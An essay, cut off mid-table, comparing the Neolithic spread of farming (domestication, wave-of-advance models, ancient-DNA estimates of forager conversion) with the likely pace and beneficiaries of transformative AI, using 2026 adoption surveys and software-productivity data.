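# What the Neolithic transition suggests about the pace and winners of transformative AI

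## What is being compared

The Neolithic transition is the change from living by foraging (hunting, fishing and gathering wild plants) to living mainly by farming and herding. It began separately in several parts of the world from about 12,000 years ago, as the last ice age ended. Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that causes a change comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters compare the two partly because few changes in history have been that large, and partly because the usual definition of transformative AI already refers to the agricultural revolution.

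### From foraging to farming

Hunting and gathering was the main way of life for more than 95 per cent of our species' roughly 200,000 years, according to Larson, Piperno and colleagues (2014) in *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies*. Then, within a few thousand years, groups with no known contact took up farming on several continents. In *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (2024), Matranga counts seven independent inventions of farming between about 12,000 and 5,000 years ago: in the Fertile Crescent, sub-Saharan Africa, north China, south China, the Andes, Mexico and eastern North America. Mishra and Tol (2026), in *Climate change, sea level rise, and the agricultural revolution*, repeat his analysis with different climate data and add an eighth, New Guinea, where people domesticated banana and taro.

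Farming began first in the Fertile Crescent. *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2023) dates the domestication of millet in China to between 10,300 and 8,700 years ago, and that of rice in the lower Yangtze valley to between 6,900 and 6,600 years ago. Mexican foragers had begun to change maize and squash more than 9,000 years ago. Farming in sub-Saharan Africa and eastern North America began near the recent end of Matranga's range.

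Other counts are higher. Larson and colleagues accept at least eleven centres, and *Domestication and the evolution of crops* (Alam and Purugganan, 2024) gives at least 24 areas where crops were first domesticated. The numbers differ partly because archaeologists cannot always tell whether a region began farming independently or was inspired by its neighbours.

Domestication is the genetic change of plants and animals under human management until they depend on that management. In extreme cases, such as maize and cauliflower, the plant can no longer propagate itself in nature (Doebley 2006, *The Molecular Genetics of Crop Domestication*). Cereals show how such dependence can arise. The ear of wild wheat or barley shatters when ripe, so the grains fall and seed themselves. A few plants carry a mutation that keeps the ear whole, and in the wild they leave few offspring. But a gatherer who cuts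 the stalks with a sickle loses the loose grain and carries home the grain that stayed on. If people sow some of that harvest, the next crop contains a slightly larger share of ears that stay whole. After enough repetitions, the whole crop depends on people to sow it, even if nobody intended this.

Researchers disagree about how many repetitions were needed. Some have argued that the change took 100 to 200 years, while Larson and colleagues report some 2,000 to 4,000 years for wheat, barley and rice. Brown (2018), in *The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition From Hunting-Gathering*, cites 1990 experiments in which Hillman and Davies showed that the trait could take over quickly even if farmers did not intend it, provided that they managed their plots efficiently and kept them apart from wild plants. *When half is more than the whole*, a perspective article on wheat, calls for a fresh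 look at how archaeologists interpret the proportions of shattering and non-shattering remains, on which the slow estimates partly rest. Most crops are not cereals, and one American squash lost its bitterness within about 800 years of the first signs of its domestication, perhaps because people could taste the difference and choose. The evidence favours slow change in the Old World cereals, but this is a weaker generalisation for other crops.

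The meaning of "domestication" is contested. *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* (Spengler, Tang and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the word for any heritable change that results from interaction with humans, which would include changes in garden weeds and in birds that visit feeders. This definition suits biologists who want a term free of assumptions about human purpose. A narrower definition that includes dependence is more useful for explaining how people and crops came to rely on each other.

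Where farming began, it developed too gradually for "revolution" to be a good description. Stock and colleagues describe the Levant, the western part of the Fertile Crescent, where foragers at some sites were already using wild grain and building shelters 20,000 years ago. The Natufians, who lived there from about 14,500 to 11,600 years ago, built in stone, ground wild cereals and left the earliest known traces of bread. By 11,000 years ago people lived in larger permanent settlements and stored grain. By 9,000 years ago the change was well under way, though people still hunted and gathered. Settling down, storing food, sowing and depending on domesticated crops were separate steps, and millennia passed between the first and the last. Mishra and Tol, citing the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow, add that some populations adopted parts of the farming way of life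 and later dropped them.

The word fits better where farming arrived from outside as a working package. In southern Europe, Stock and colleagues date the whole adoption to between about 8,000 and 7,500 years ago. The word also fits if it refers to the size of the change rather than its speed. Even 4,000 years is only 2 per cent of the time *Homo sapiens* has existed.

### Transformative AI

The term "transformative AI" goes back to Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. He wanted a name for AI that mattered enormously, whether or not it resembled a human mind. He considered the agricultural and industrial revolutions the most important developments in history, so he first defined transformative AI as any AI that sets off a change at least as large as either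 of them. He also argues that because farming and industry both brought such changes within the last 10,000 years or so, it would be a mistake to dismiss a third as unprecedented or impossible.

Because that definition leaves much to judgment, Karnofsky adds a more detailed one, which AI can meet in any of three ways. The first is to be able to do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive a transition of this size. The second is to be able to perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages. The third is to be the main driver of such a transition itself, for instance through surveillance or autonomous weapons. Only the second avoids a judgment about what counts as comparable to the shift to farming or industry.

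Neither definition specifies who gains, and their only constraint on speed is the assumption that later observers would recognise the change as a transition. An AI that remade the economy could qualify whether it took five years or two centuries. Anyone who draws conclusions about pace or winners from the Neolithic is adding something that neither definition contains.

Karnofsky argues that the old revolutions might be relevant to AI because both came largely from new technologies and ideas, developed through "applied human intelligence". If intelligence produced those changes, then much more of it might produce another. This premise is shakier for farming. Spengler and colleagues report that since about 2009 the field has moved towards seeing early domestication as slow and unplanned. They would avoid the sentence "ancient people domesticated wheat", and prefer to say that wheat evolved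 new traits in response to what people did. Brown responds that a slow process can still involve thought. He divides it into tending wild stands, sowing wild seed in new plots, improving the soil, and the final spread of the domesticated traits. Someone who clears competing plants this year has to foresee a better harvest next year, and has to leave some of the food uneaten. This is a good argument that people planned cultivation, but a much weaker one that they planned the genetic change, so Karnofsky's premise holds for the first and is doubtful for the second.

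*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) compares four definitions of transformative AI. Besides Karnofsky's, it lists one by Allan Dafoe (AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power"), one by Michael Horowitz (AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence), and one by Baobao Zhang and Dafoe that uses the industrial revolution alone as its measure. Only Karnofsky's mentions agriculture.

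Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think the word "transformative" covers too much, so they divide it by the breadth and extremity of the change. AI is *narrowly transformative* if it permanently alters one domain, as nuclear weapons altered warfare. It is *transformative* if it alters most important aspects of life, as electricity did. It is *radically transformative* if it also shifts the basic measures of human progress and well-being, and only this level matches the agricultural and industrial revolutions. At all three levels the change is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. Karnofsky uses "transformative AI" for the radical level. A good deal of confusion arises because some people use the word for a change like electricity while others mean one like the agricultural revolution.

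Open Philanthropy ran into the same confusion and published a note on it, *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*. The note charts six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the industrial revolution changed them more than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war did. The agricultural revolution, the other benchmark for transformative AI, is missing because most of it happened before there were records. Evidence about it has to come from bones, seeds, house floors and DNA.

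### Three claims about farming

When farming enters arguments about AI, it usually does so through three claims. All three are popular summaries of research, and each needs testing.

One claim about the Neolithic transition is that farming spread slowly. Stock and colleagues' dates make this plausible at the scale of a continent. Farming was well established in the Levant by 9,000 years ago, reached southern Europe about a thousand years later, and became widespread in the eastern Baltic only around 4,000 years ago. Archaeologists summarise such records as a front speed, the average distance the edge of the farming area advanced each year. This average can hide long halts and sudden jumps.

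Another claim is that farming made the average person less healthy. Matranga treats this as established, noting that the first farmers were shorter than hunter-gatherers and had more joint disease, which suggests that they ate less and worked harder. Stock and colleagues call this the dominant paradigm but question it, because many studies treat the transition as a clean switch, when people often mixed foraging and farming for a long period.

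The last is that farming created lasting hierarchies. Spengler and colleagues open their article by stating that domestication permitted cities and social hierarchies, and Matranga cites work by Ola Olsson and Christopher Paik that links long-sustained farming to more autocratic societies. "Permitted" is much weaker than "created", and popular versions tend to omit this distinction. In a 1987 essay quoted in *The Invention of Agriculture*, an episode of the podcast Good on Paper, Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history and blamed it for "starvation, warfare, and tyranny".

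If farming spread slowly, that would be reassuring about AI, because a similar pace would leave time to adjust. If average health fell, that would be a warning that a more productive technology can leave ordinary people worse off. Lasting hierarchy would suggest that whoever gains most from AI might keep that advantage for a very long time.

### Pace, winners and mechanisms

"Pace" can refer to at least three things: how long it takes to invent something, how long others take to adopt it, and how long it takes to change the economy. Alam and Purugganan note that people in Mexico had begun to domesticate maize and squash more than 9,000 years ago, but recognisable large-scale food production appears only about 4,000 years ago. The transition took about 5,000 years if measured from the first crop to the farming economy. A forecaster who counts only from the appearance of large-scale production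 will get a much shorter figure.

Different causes can also govern different stages. In Mishra and Tol's statistical analysis, denser populations were more likely to invent farming, but density had no clear effect on adoption. Having farmers next door mattered a great deal for adoption. The result on invention is fragile because it rests on seven or eight events, but the distinction between the two stages is sound. For AI, the corresponding dates are when a system can first do a job, when firms and governments hand the job over, and when wages or output visibly change. Open Philanthropy adds the date when the outcome is more or less settled. It says the effects of the industrial revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, before most of them had arrived.

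"Winners" can refer to several groups, and one can gain while another loses. The individuals who lived through the change may have eaten worse than their grandparents. An elite could do well in a society whose average member did badly. A lineage wins by leaving more descendants, even if they are neither healthy nor free. In Britain, on the evidence that Stock and colleagues review, farmers from the continent replaced the local foragers. Regions can gain over much longer periods, as in Diamond's argument that early adopters of farming acquired technological advantages that later influenced colonialism. Later generations inherited more food, more people and more specialised labour, which Matranga lists as the obvious long-term benefits. People who disagree about whether farming was a success may therefore agree on every fact but have different groups in mind.

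A finding about farming bears on AI only if the mechanism that produced it has a counterpart in AI. Cereals, for example, took 2,000 to 4,000 years to lose their shattering ears, because annual plants breed once a year and selection on them was often weak. Software has no growing season, so this delay is no reason to expect AI to develop slowly. AI could still develop slowly, though, because it may meet obstacles that farming never had.

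The long gap in Mexico is a harder case. If it arose because people had to reorganise settlement, storage and work before maize could support them, AI has a plausible counterpart. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that technologies such as electricity often raise productivity only after many complementary innovations. But if early maize yielded too little to live on, the counterpart would be an AI system that is not yet good enough. The length of the delay would then depend on how fast such systems improve, which we cannot infer from five thousand years of plant breeding.

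## How farming spread and what set its speed

Once a region had a working set of crops and animals, farming could spread to new land by demic or cultural diffusion. In demic diffusion, farmers move there, and their descendants fill the land because more of their children survive than foragers' children do. In cultural diffusion, the foragers who already live there learn to farm. Both can produce the same map of when farming arrived in each place, and archaeologists argued for decades over which had carried farming across Europe. The answer affects what we can infer from farming's slow spread, because people can learn a new practice much faster than a population can grow.

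### The wave of advance

In 1971 Albert Ammerman and Luca Cavalli-Sforza used 53 early sites to measure how fast farming had spread across Europe, and found a speed of about 1 km a year. They then used the wave of advance, a model from population biology, to examine whether the growth and movement of farming families could explain that speed without foragers learning to farm.

The model needs two quantities. One is the growth rate *a*, the yearly rate at which a small farming population increases when land is plentiful. The other is the diffusion coefficient *D*, which measures how far people settle from their birthplace. If Δ² is the average squared distance that people move in a generation, and *T* is the length of a generation, then *D* = Δ²/4*T*. The density of farmers, *p*, changes over time as follows:

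∂*p*/∂*t* = *D*∇²*p* + *ap*(1 − *p*/*p*max)

The first term describes people moving from crowded land to emptier land. The second represents births minus deaths, which falls to zero as density approaches *p*max, the highest density the land can support.

Imagine a few families who settle just beyond the edge of the farmed area. Land is plentiful there, so their numbers grow at nearly the full rate *a*. Their children fill the strip, and some of them settle beyond it in turn. To find the speed *v* of this advance, suppose that density ahead of the front thins out exponentially with distance, at a rate *k*. Putting that shape into the equation gives *v* = *Dk* + *a*/*k*. The smallest value this expression can take is

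*v* = 2√(*aD*)

and a front that starts from a limited area, as farming did, settles down to this minimum speed.

In the formula, the speed of the front depends only on conditions at its sparsely populated leading edge. *Speed and shape of population fronts with density-dependent diffusion* (Stokes, Rogers and James, 2024) shows this for animals moving into new territory. As long as dispersal at the edge is not too weak, changing how the animals move in crowded areas barely alters the front. The formula for farming does not include the maximum density *p*max, so better harvests on land that is already full do not speed up the advance. Speed depends on the square root of the growth rate *a*, so doubling *a* makes the front only about 40 per cent faster.

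Fort and Méndez (1999), in *Time-Delayed Theory of the Neolithic Transition in Europe*, give the classic values for the growth rate *a* and the diffusion coefficient *D*. Records of two populations that settled empty land give *a* = 0.032 per year, so the population doubles in about 22 years. Observations of Ethiopian shifting cultivators and Aboriginal Australians give a mean squared displacement of 1,544 km² per generation, or a typical move of 39 km. With a generation of 25 years, *D* is 1,544/(4 × 25), or about 15.4 km² per year, and the speed is 2√(0.032 × 15.4), or about 1.4 km per year.

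That is too fast, and Fort and Méndez traced the excess to an unrealistic assumption. The simple equation lets people disperse continuously from birth, whereas real children stay with their parents until they grow up. Allowing for a delay of one generation between moves changes the formula to

*v* = 2√(*aD*) / (1 + *aT*/2)

With the same values the denominator is 1.4, and the speed falls to about 1.0 km a year.

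The model matches the archaeology impressively well for one so simple, but none of these inputs comes from Neolithic people. The growth rate is better supported than the dispersal distance. Fort (2025), in *Tendencies in the Tempo of Prehistoric Agricultural Expansions*, reports that five preindustrial populations grew at similar rates, and that the proportion of young people in early farming cemeteries suggests the same range. Nobody has yet measured how far Neolithic people moved, but Fort suggests that geneticists could do so by identifying parents and children buried in different places.

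### Speeds on the ground

Archaeologists measure the speed by plotting the earliest radiocarbon date for farming at each site against the site's distance from a presumed origin, then fitting a line. *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe* (Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman, 2005) did this for 735 sites, using several possible origins and measuring distance both in a straight line and by routes that avoid long sea crossings. Its estimates range from 0.6 to 1.3 km a year, while the delayed model predicts 0.6 to 1.1 for plausible inputs. At that pace, farming took more than 3,000 years, or about 100 generations, to reach north-west Europe.

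Fort's review collects 20 such measurements from around the world. Some of them are:

| Expansion | Speed (km a year) |
|---|---|
| Europe and the Near East as a whole | 0.9–1.3 |
| Rice in mainland East Asia | 0.7–1.3 |
| Saladoid-Barrancoid farmers in the Amazon | 0.6–1.0 |
| Rice in Japan | 1.6–2.5 |
| Khoekhoe herders in south-west Africa | 1.2–3.6 |
| Central Balkans | 1.2–2.1 |
| The Alps | 0.09–0.14 |
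| Western Mediterranean coast | 7.5–10.6 |

Fort concludes that prehistoric farming tended to spread at about 1 km a year over large distances inland. The pattern is loose, since seven of his twelve large-scale cases have ranges that exclude 1.0 km a year, six of them on the fast side. The figure still works well as a rule of thumb, accurate to within a factor of about two. The speeds for rice growers in Asia and for maize and manioc growers in South America are strikingly close to the speed for wheat growers in Europe.

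Farming spread along the western Mediterranean coast about nine times as fast as it crossed Europe as a whole, which implies that people settled some 300 km from their birthplace in each generation, against about 50 km inland. Fort attributes the difference to boats. A person can walk 50 km in a long day, and a good sailing boat could cover 300 km in one or two, so in both cases migrants could still visit their parents. But boats did not always make farming spread quickly. Farming seems to have taken about 2,300 years to get from Cyprus to southern Italy, roughly 1,500 km away, although people on both shores used boats. Pinhasi and colleagues call this slowness a puzzle, and it is still unexplained.

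### How much foragers learned

Foragers may have learned to farm even if the predicted speed matches the observed one. Fort gives a version of the formula that includes learning. If each farmer converts η foragers per generation, the front moves at 2√((*a* + η/*T*)*D*), because converts add to the number of farmers just as births do. Growth and dispersal are so uncertain that, on the dates alone, η could be anywhere from 0 to 2.5, and learning could account for as much as 48 per cent of the speed in Europe.

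Ancestry narrows this range, because migrants bring their genes with them and ideas do not. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, combine the two kinds of evidence. They begin with three equations along a line 3,000 km long, one each for farmers descended from the first farmers (*u*), farmers descended from foragers (*v*), and foragers (*w*). Each group disperses and grows as in the wave of advance, and the land supports twenty times as many farmers as foragers. An extra term, *L*, moves people from *w* to *v* as they take up farming. If foragers are equally ready to copy farmers and other foragers, then

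*L* = *f* × *w*(*u* + *v*) / (*u* + *v* + *w*)

where *f* is the learning rate. At the very tip of the front, where farmers are scarce, *f* is the number of foragers that each farmer converts in a year. Where farmers are the large majority, it is the share of the remaining foragers who convert in a year.

LaPolice and colleagues solved these equations over 100 generations. When *f* was about 0.004 a year or higher, the average share of early-farmer ancestry fell below half. Ancient DNA indicates that the share was above 75 per cent across Neolithic Europe, so learning must have been rarer than this rate implies.

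A line represents a continent only crudely, so the study also uses an agent-based simulation, which tracks each person separately. Each has an age, a position on a map, a way of life and a chromosome with markers that show how much of it comes from early farmers. Every year people move a few kilometres, look for a partner within 10 km, and may have a child. They die at rates derived from Neolithic skeletons, and crowding raises those rates. A forager may also become a farmer, with a probability equal to *f* times the farmers' share of the people within 10 km. Children of mixed couples grow up as farmers.

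Within realistic limits, changing *f* hardly affected the speed of the front. Learning contributed 0.5 per cent of the speed at *f* = 0.001, and more than half only when *f* rose above 0.1. In Fort's formula, *f* is added to a growth rate of about 0.03, so an *f* of 0.001 makes little difference, and taking the square root reduces the effect further. Ancestry is much more sensitive to *f*. Converts join a small population at the edge, whose children settle the next stretch of land, so forager ancestry builds up with distance. In the simulations, learning rates above 0.003 left less than half early-farmer ancestry across most of the map. Two expansions can therefore advance at the same speed and end with very different populations, so a speed taken from radiocarbon dates cannot show how many foragers learned to farm.

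To find the actual learning rate, LaPolice and colleagues used the genomes of 618 people who lived in Europe between 8,500 and 5,000 years ago. They left out anyone with more than 5 per cent ancestry from the Eurasian steppe, which came with a later migration. Among the rest, early-farmer ancestry declined by about 7.6 percentage points for every 1,000 km from the presumed starting point near Ankara. They then ran the simulation with different learning rates to see which one best reproduced this decline.

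In the best fit, about 0.1 per cent of farmers converted a forager to farming each year. The estimate was 0.07 per cent from Early Neolithic samples and 0.13 per cent from Late Neolithic samples. LaPolice and colleagues consider the early figure more representative of the expansion itself. Marriage between farmers and foragers leaves the same genetic trace as conversion. If there was no conversion, the data would fit a population in which just over 98 per cent of matings took place within each group. If both occurred, each would have been less common than if it alone explained the data.

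These estimates are less precise than their confidence intervals imply. For the map of Europe, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.000998 to 0.001023, but it covers only the statistical error within one version of the model. Other versions, with faster movement along coasts and rivers, mountains as barriers, or a different death rate, give values from about 0.0007 to 0.0011. All versions assume that yearly movements follow a bell curve and that nobody gives up farming. The learning rate also includes people who were forced to take up farming. The order of magnitude is still convincing, because 0.1 per cent a year comes to 2.5 per cent per generation, which is within the range of 1 to 8 per cent that earlier work on DNA inherited only through mothers or only through fathers gave for conversion and intermarriage.

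Farming spread across Europe at 1 km a year, a speed that depended mainly on how fast farming families grew and how far their children moved. This speed is weak evidence of how quickly foragers could have learned to farm, because so few did.

Southwest Asia is harder to interpret. Farming spread there without much change in ancestry, and geneticists had concluded that it spread more through ideas than through migration. LaPolice and colleagues argue that this evidence does not settle the matter. In their simulations, any learning rate between 0.005 and 0.1 a year keeps early-farmer ancestry from spreading far, while population growth and movement still account for most of the speed. They call such an expansion mainly demic, which accurately describes its speed. But most of the farmers far from the origin would be descendants of foragers who had taken up farming, and many readers would call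 that cultural diffusion.

### Invention and adoption across the world

Genetic evidence of this quality exists only for Europe. For a global view, Mishra and Tol divide the land into 1,090 cells, each about 400 km from north to south, and time into steps of 500 years. They use this grid to test Matranga's explanation for the invention of farming. He argues that the seasons in some regions grew more extreme as the ice age ended. Foragers there had plenty of food in one part of the year and little in another, so they began to store it. Their stores kept them in one place, and once they were settled and storing grain, it was easier for them to take up farming.

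The pattern Matranga found also appears in their data. Places where the gap between the warmest and coldest months was one degree wider adopted farming about 110 to 180 years earlier, depending on the climate reconstruction and which other factors the calculation includes. The result for adoption holds up in every check they try, but the result for invention is weaker. An extra degree raises the odds that a cell will invent farming in a given 500 years by about 15 per cent, but this is not statistically significant under a stricter test suited to only seven or eight events. Matranga's account is a reasonable but tentative explanation of where farming began.

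Having neighbours who farmed affected adoption far more than the seasons did. If a neighbouring cell had farming in the previous period, the odds that a cell would acquire it were about 21 times as high, or 10 times as high if the analysis starts in 10,000 BCE. A wave of advance would produce this pattern, since a front that moves 1 km a year covers 500 km in one 500-year period, slightly more than the height of a cell. Learning from neighbours would produce it too. Mishra and Tol acknowledge that they cannot separate migration from the spread of knowledge, so their result establishes only that contact with farmers mattered.

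### Delays before and during the spread

The wave of advance describes how farming spread once it was ready to expand, and getting to that point took longer than some of the later expansions. Farming stayed near where it began during the millennia it took to domesticate the Old World cereals. In a simulation Fort describes, a wave that starts from Jericho at the date of its oldest Neolithic remains, almost 11,900 years ago, reaches Europe about 2,000 years too early. The arrival dates are right if the wave starts about 9,000 years ago, by which time communities in the Near East had combined crops and animals from several places into one package.

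Other centres had a similar delay. In the Zagros mountains of western Iran, people cultivated wild barley, wheat and lentils for more than 2,000 years before domesticated forms appeared. In China, people grew rice for a thousand years or more before it was fully domesticated, and it spread little or not at all until then. Fort does not say why half-domesticated crops spread so little. Perhaps they yielded too little outside the areas where their wild relatives thrived.

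Once the crops were fully domesticated, farmers still had to make them grow in unfamiliar climates. Mishra and Tol estimate their progress by plotting the temperature and rainfall of all land under crops at a given date and drawing the smallest convex boundary around the points. In 9000 BCE the boundary enclosed average temperatures of 9 to 18°C and annual rainfall of 0.2 to 0.8 metres, and about 5 million km² of the world's land had a climate within it. By the year 0, 125 million km² had a climate within the expanded boundary. Rising seas removed a little of this land and changes in climate added even less, so Mishra and Tol attribute nearly all of the increase to better farming methods.

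The direction of this result is surely right, but the size of the increase is less certain. The boundary encloses every climate between the extremes, including some that nobody farmed, and it ignores soil. It also widens whenever farming begins independently in a different climate, so rice in the wet Yangtze valley counts as progress even if wheat farmers had learned nothing new. The cropland data are also a reconstruction, and for 9000 BCE they include only 277 farmed cells on a much finer grid. The estimate does show that the growth came in bursts. The farmable area grew by more than 31 million km² between 7000 and 6000 BCE, but by only about 0.3 million km² between 4000 and 3000 BCE.

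Farming also spread through Europe in bursts, a pattern the French archaeologist Jean Guilaine calls arrhythmic, with long pauses between rapid advances. It seems to have paused for 1,500 to 2,000 years between central and western Anatolia. On the inland route from the Balkans towards the North Sea, the front slowed from about 1.6 km a year to a standstill in northern Germany.

Fort prefers to explain that northern halt by competition with foragers for space, an explanation he helped to develop. Isern, Fort and Vander Linden (2012), in *Space Competition and Time Delays in Human Range Expansions*, measured the slowdown from 902 early sites and linked it to the dense forager populations of northern Europe, who left farmers less room. A more obvious explanation is the cold. Crops from southwest Asia did worse in cool, wet places with less sunlight, and poor harvests would have reduced the growth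 rate *a*. Fort doubts this explanation, pointing out that early farmers who entered a new area kept the crops that did well and dropped the rest, so they didn't need to wait for the others to adapt.

In the simplest version of this idea, the speed is 2√(*aD*(1 − *m*)), where *m* is the density of foragers as a fraction of its value at the northern end of the route. Fort stresses that the formula matches the observed slowdown without any adjustable numbers. But *m* equals 1 at the northern end by definition, so the predicted speed there must be zero. The match to the gradual decline therefore supports the formula, but the match to the halt does not. Cold and competition may well have combined to slow farming, because a poor harvest matters more where someone else already holds the good fishing grounds. The slowdown is well established, but its cause is still open, and Fort says the same of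 the pauses elsewhere in Europe.

### Where learning did more

Some innovations of the same period spread much faster than farming. Foragers in eastern Europe passed pottery westwards at 6 to 10 km a year, far faster than any inland migration of farmers in Fort's review. In the Near East, pottery spread rapidly among people who already farmed.

Cavalli-Sforza's explanation was that farming is harder to learn than pot-making. An adult can quickly pick up pot-making from a neighbour. Farming takes years to master and changes where people live, what they eat and how they spend the year, so few adults make the switch. Children who grow up on a farm learn it from their parents, but they cannot spread it until they are old enough to leave home.

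Herding may lie in between. Fort finds that learning could have supplied more than half the speed in only one of seven expansions, that of the Khoekhoe, who brought sheep and cattle into south-west Africa from about 2,200 years ago. The possible range is 3 to 68 per cent, too wide to show whether it did. Human DNA from the Sahara, about 7,000 years old, is better evidence, and it suggests that herding spread there largely by cultural diffusion.

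Learning may also have mattered more where people already knew part of what they needed. Wheat and barley spread through India at 1.7 to 1.9 km a year, perhaps because communities there had already domesticated plants of their own and could add new ones. Intermarriage may have helped rice farming spread through Japan. Both explanations are inferred mainly from speed, and a tendency to move forwards instead of in all directions would speed up a front just as well. The evidence is firmer along the Danube, at fishing settlements such as Lepenski Vir in Serbia, where archaeology and DNA both show unusually close contact between foragers and farmers. Even in Europe, where the average was one convert a year for every thousand farmers, the two groups mixed far more in some places.

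## Whether AI faces the same limits on speed

In the wave-of-advance model, farming can spread no faster than farming families multiply and resettle. AI's spread does not depend on births, so this limit does not apply to it. But before AI can change an economy, developers must build a model that can do the work, and someone must install the computing power to run it and give people access. Firms must then change how they operate, and in some fields the law must allow those changes. A delay in any of these steps would hold back AI's effects, even if the other steps were instant.

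### Models, chips and access

AI developers do not have to wait for a harvest between attempts, and they will move even faster if AI takes over some of the research. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) distinguishes three generations of AI coding tools, all released since 2022, a period in which an early wheat grower would have had about four harvests. The first generation suggested code as the programmer typed, the second wrote and edited code alongside the programmer, and the third carries out whole tasks on its own.

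Anyone who has a finished model can copy it in seconds, whereas a farming family needed some twenty years to raise another farmer. But a copy needs a computer to run on, and chips, buildings and power lines take time to make. These limit how many copies can work at once, so they are AI's nearest counterpart to the growth rate *a* in the farming formula.

Unlike a birth rate, this limit responds quickly to money. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman Sachs estimates that AI-related investment worldwide will exceed $1 trillion in 2026, and that US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level. The bank also estimates that construction employment linked to data centres was 212,000 jobs above its normal trend in the spring of 2026 and 319,000 above it in December, an increase of half in about six months. By comparison, farming families with plenty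 of land took about 22 years to double in number.

Spending and jobs are only rough proxies for computing power, since higher prices can inflate spending and construction jobs appear before a data centre is working. In McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), about 20 per cent of respondents said operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI. Most did not report this problem, so a shortage of affordable computing can explain only part of any delay.

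Farming usually spread from neighbouring farmers, but AI can reach any place with an internet connection and a company willing to sell there. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29 per cent of new functions in the Python language in the United States, and that the American lead over other countries is modest and shrinking. The estimates come from a program trained to recognise AI-written functions in the work of 160,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. This pattern does not resemble farming's advance from one place to the next, though it is weak evidence about other trades because programmers are unusually well connected.

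### How far AI had spread by late 2026

According to the US Census Bureau survey that Lichtenberg cites, 25.0 per cent of American businesses were using AI in late 2026, meaning they had used it in any business function in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) gives 3.7 per cent for September 2023, but part of this nearly sevenfold rise comes from a change in the survey question. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and on that question the share had reached about 10 per cent. Broadening the question immediately raised the share to about 18 per cent.

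On the broader question alone, the share rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's chart of the Census data. Most of this rise came after the spring. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share hovered between 17 and 20 per cent until early May. The wording changed again on 19 October, when an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*), so the 25.0 per cent may partly reflect how businesses understood the new term.

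Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. By Willison's averages, about 41 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI in October 2026, compared with 21 to 24 per cent of firms with fewer than 50. The share of firms using AI therefore understates the share of workers whose employers use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, puts adoption in the winter of 2025–26 at 18 per cent of firms, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees.

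Surveys of workers give even higher figures. In August 2026, Gallup found that 53 per cent of US employees used AI in their job at least a few times a year, 32 per cent at least a few times a week, and 16 per cent daily. In 2023, 21 per cent reported any use, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Kemp reports in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* that 47 per cent of workers said in the second quarter of 2026 that their organisation had integrated AI tools, up from 41 per cent one quarter earlier.

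Other published figures for firms run as high as McKinsey's, which is nearly nine in ten. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, attributes the disagreement to whom each survey counts. The payments company Ramp found that 55.9 per cent of businesses in its sample paid for AI in September 2026, but its customers are not typical firms, and a payment does not prove that anyone used the product. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. The Census sample is the most representative of American business, and its figure is the lowest.

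Even that number grew quickly compared with the uptake of farming in the Neolithic. Between November 2025 and October 2026, about 9 per cent of the firms that had not been using AI took it up, net of any that stopped. The comparable rate at which foragers in Neolithic Europe took up farming was at most about 0.1 per cent a year. But the two rates measure very different commitments. Foragers who became farmers changed how they lived, while the Census Bureau counts a shop as using AI even if its owner only asked a chatbot to write one advertisement.

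Hours of use show how deeply AI has entered working life better than the number of users does. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2 per cent of workers in a national tracker used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026. They used it for only 6.3 per cent of all working hours, and it saved an estimated 2.2 per cent of those hours overall. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed more than 38,000 American adults, found that 9 per cent of workers accounted for more than half of all the hours saved.

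### From use to finished work

Most firms had not yet seen an effect from AI in their accounts. In McKinsey's survey, 80 per cent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37 per cent credited it with any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

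These are opinions, and an executive may not notice a small gain or know what caused a large one. Demirer and colleagues measured the gap between use and effect more directly for software developers. They combined the public activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of when each began using AI tools. They compared each new user with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when that generation of tools was less widespread.

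Software passes through several stages on its way to users. A programmer writes lines of code, bundles related changes into a commit, and submits them to colleagues for review in a pull request. Eventually the team packages the project as a release. Demirer and colleagues counted the output of each stage after developers had adopted all three generations of tools:

| Output per developer | Relative to no AI tools |
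|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
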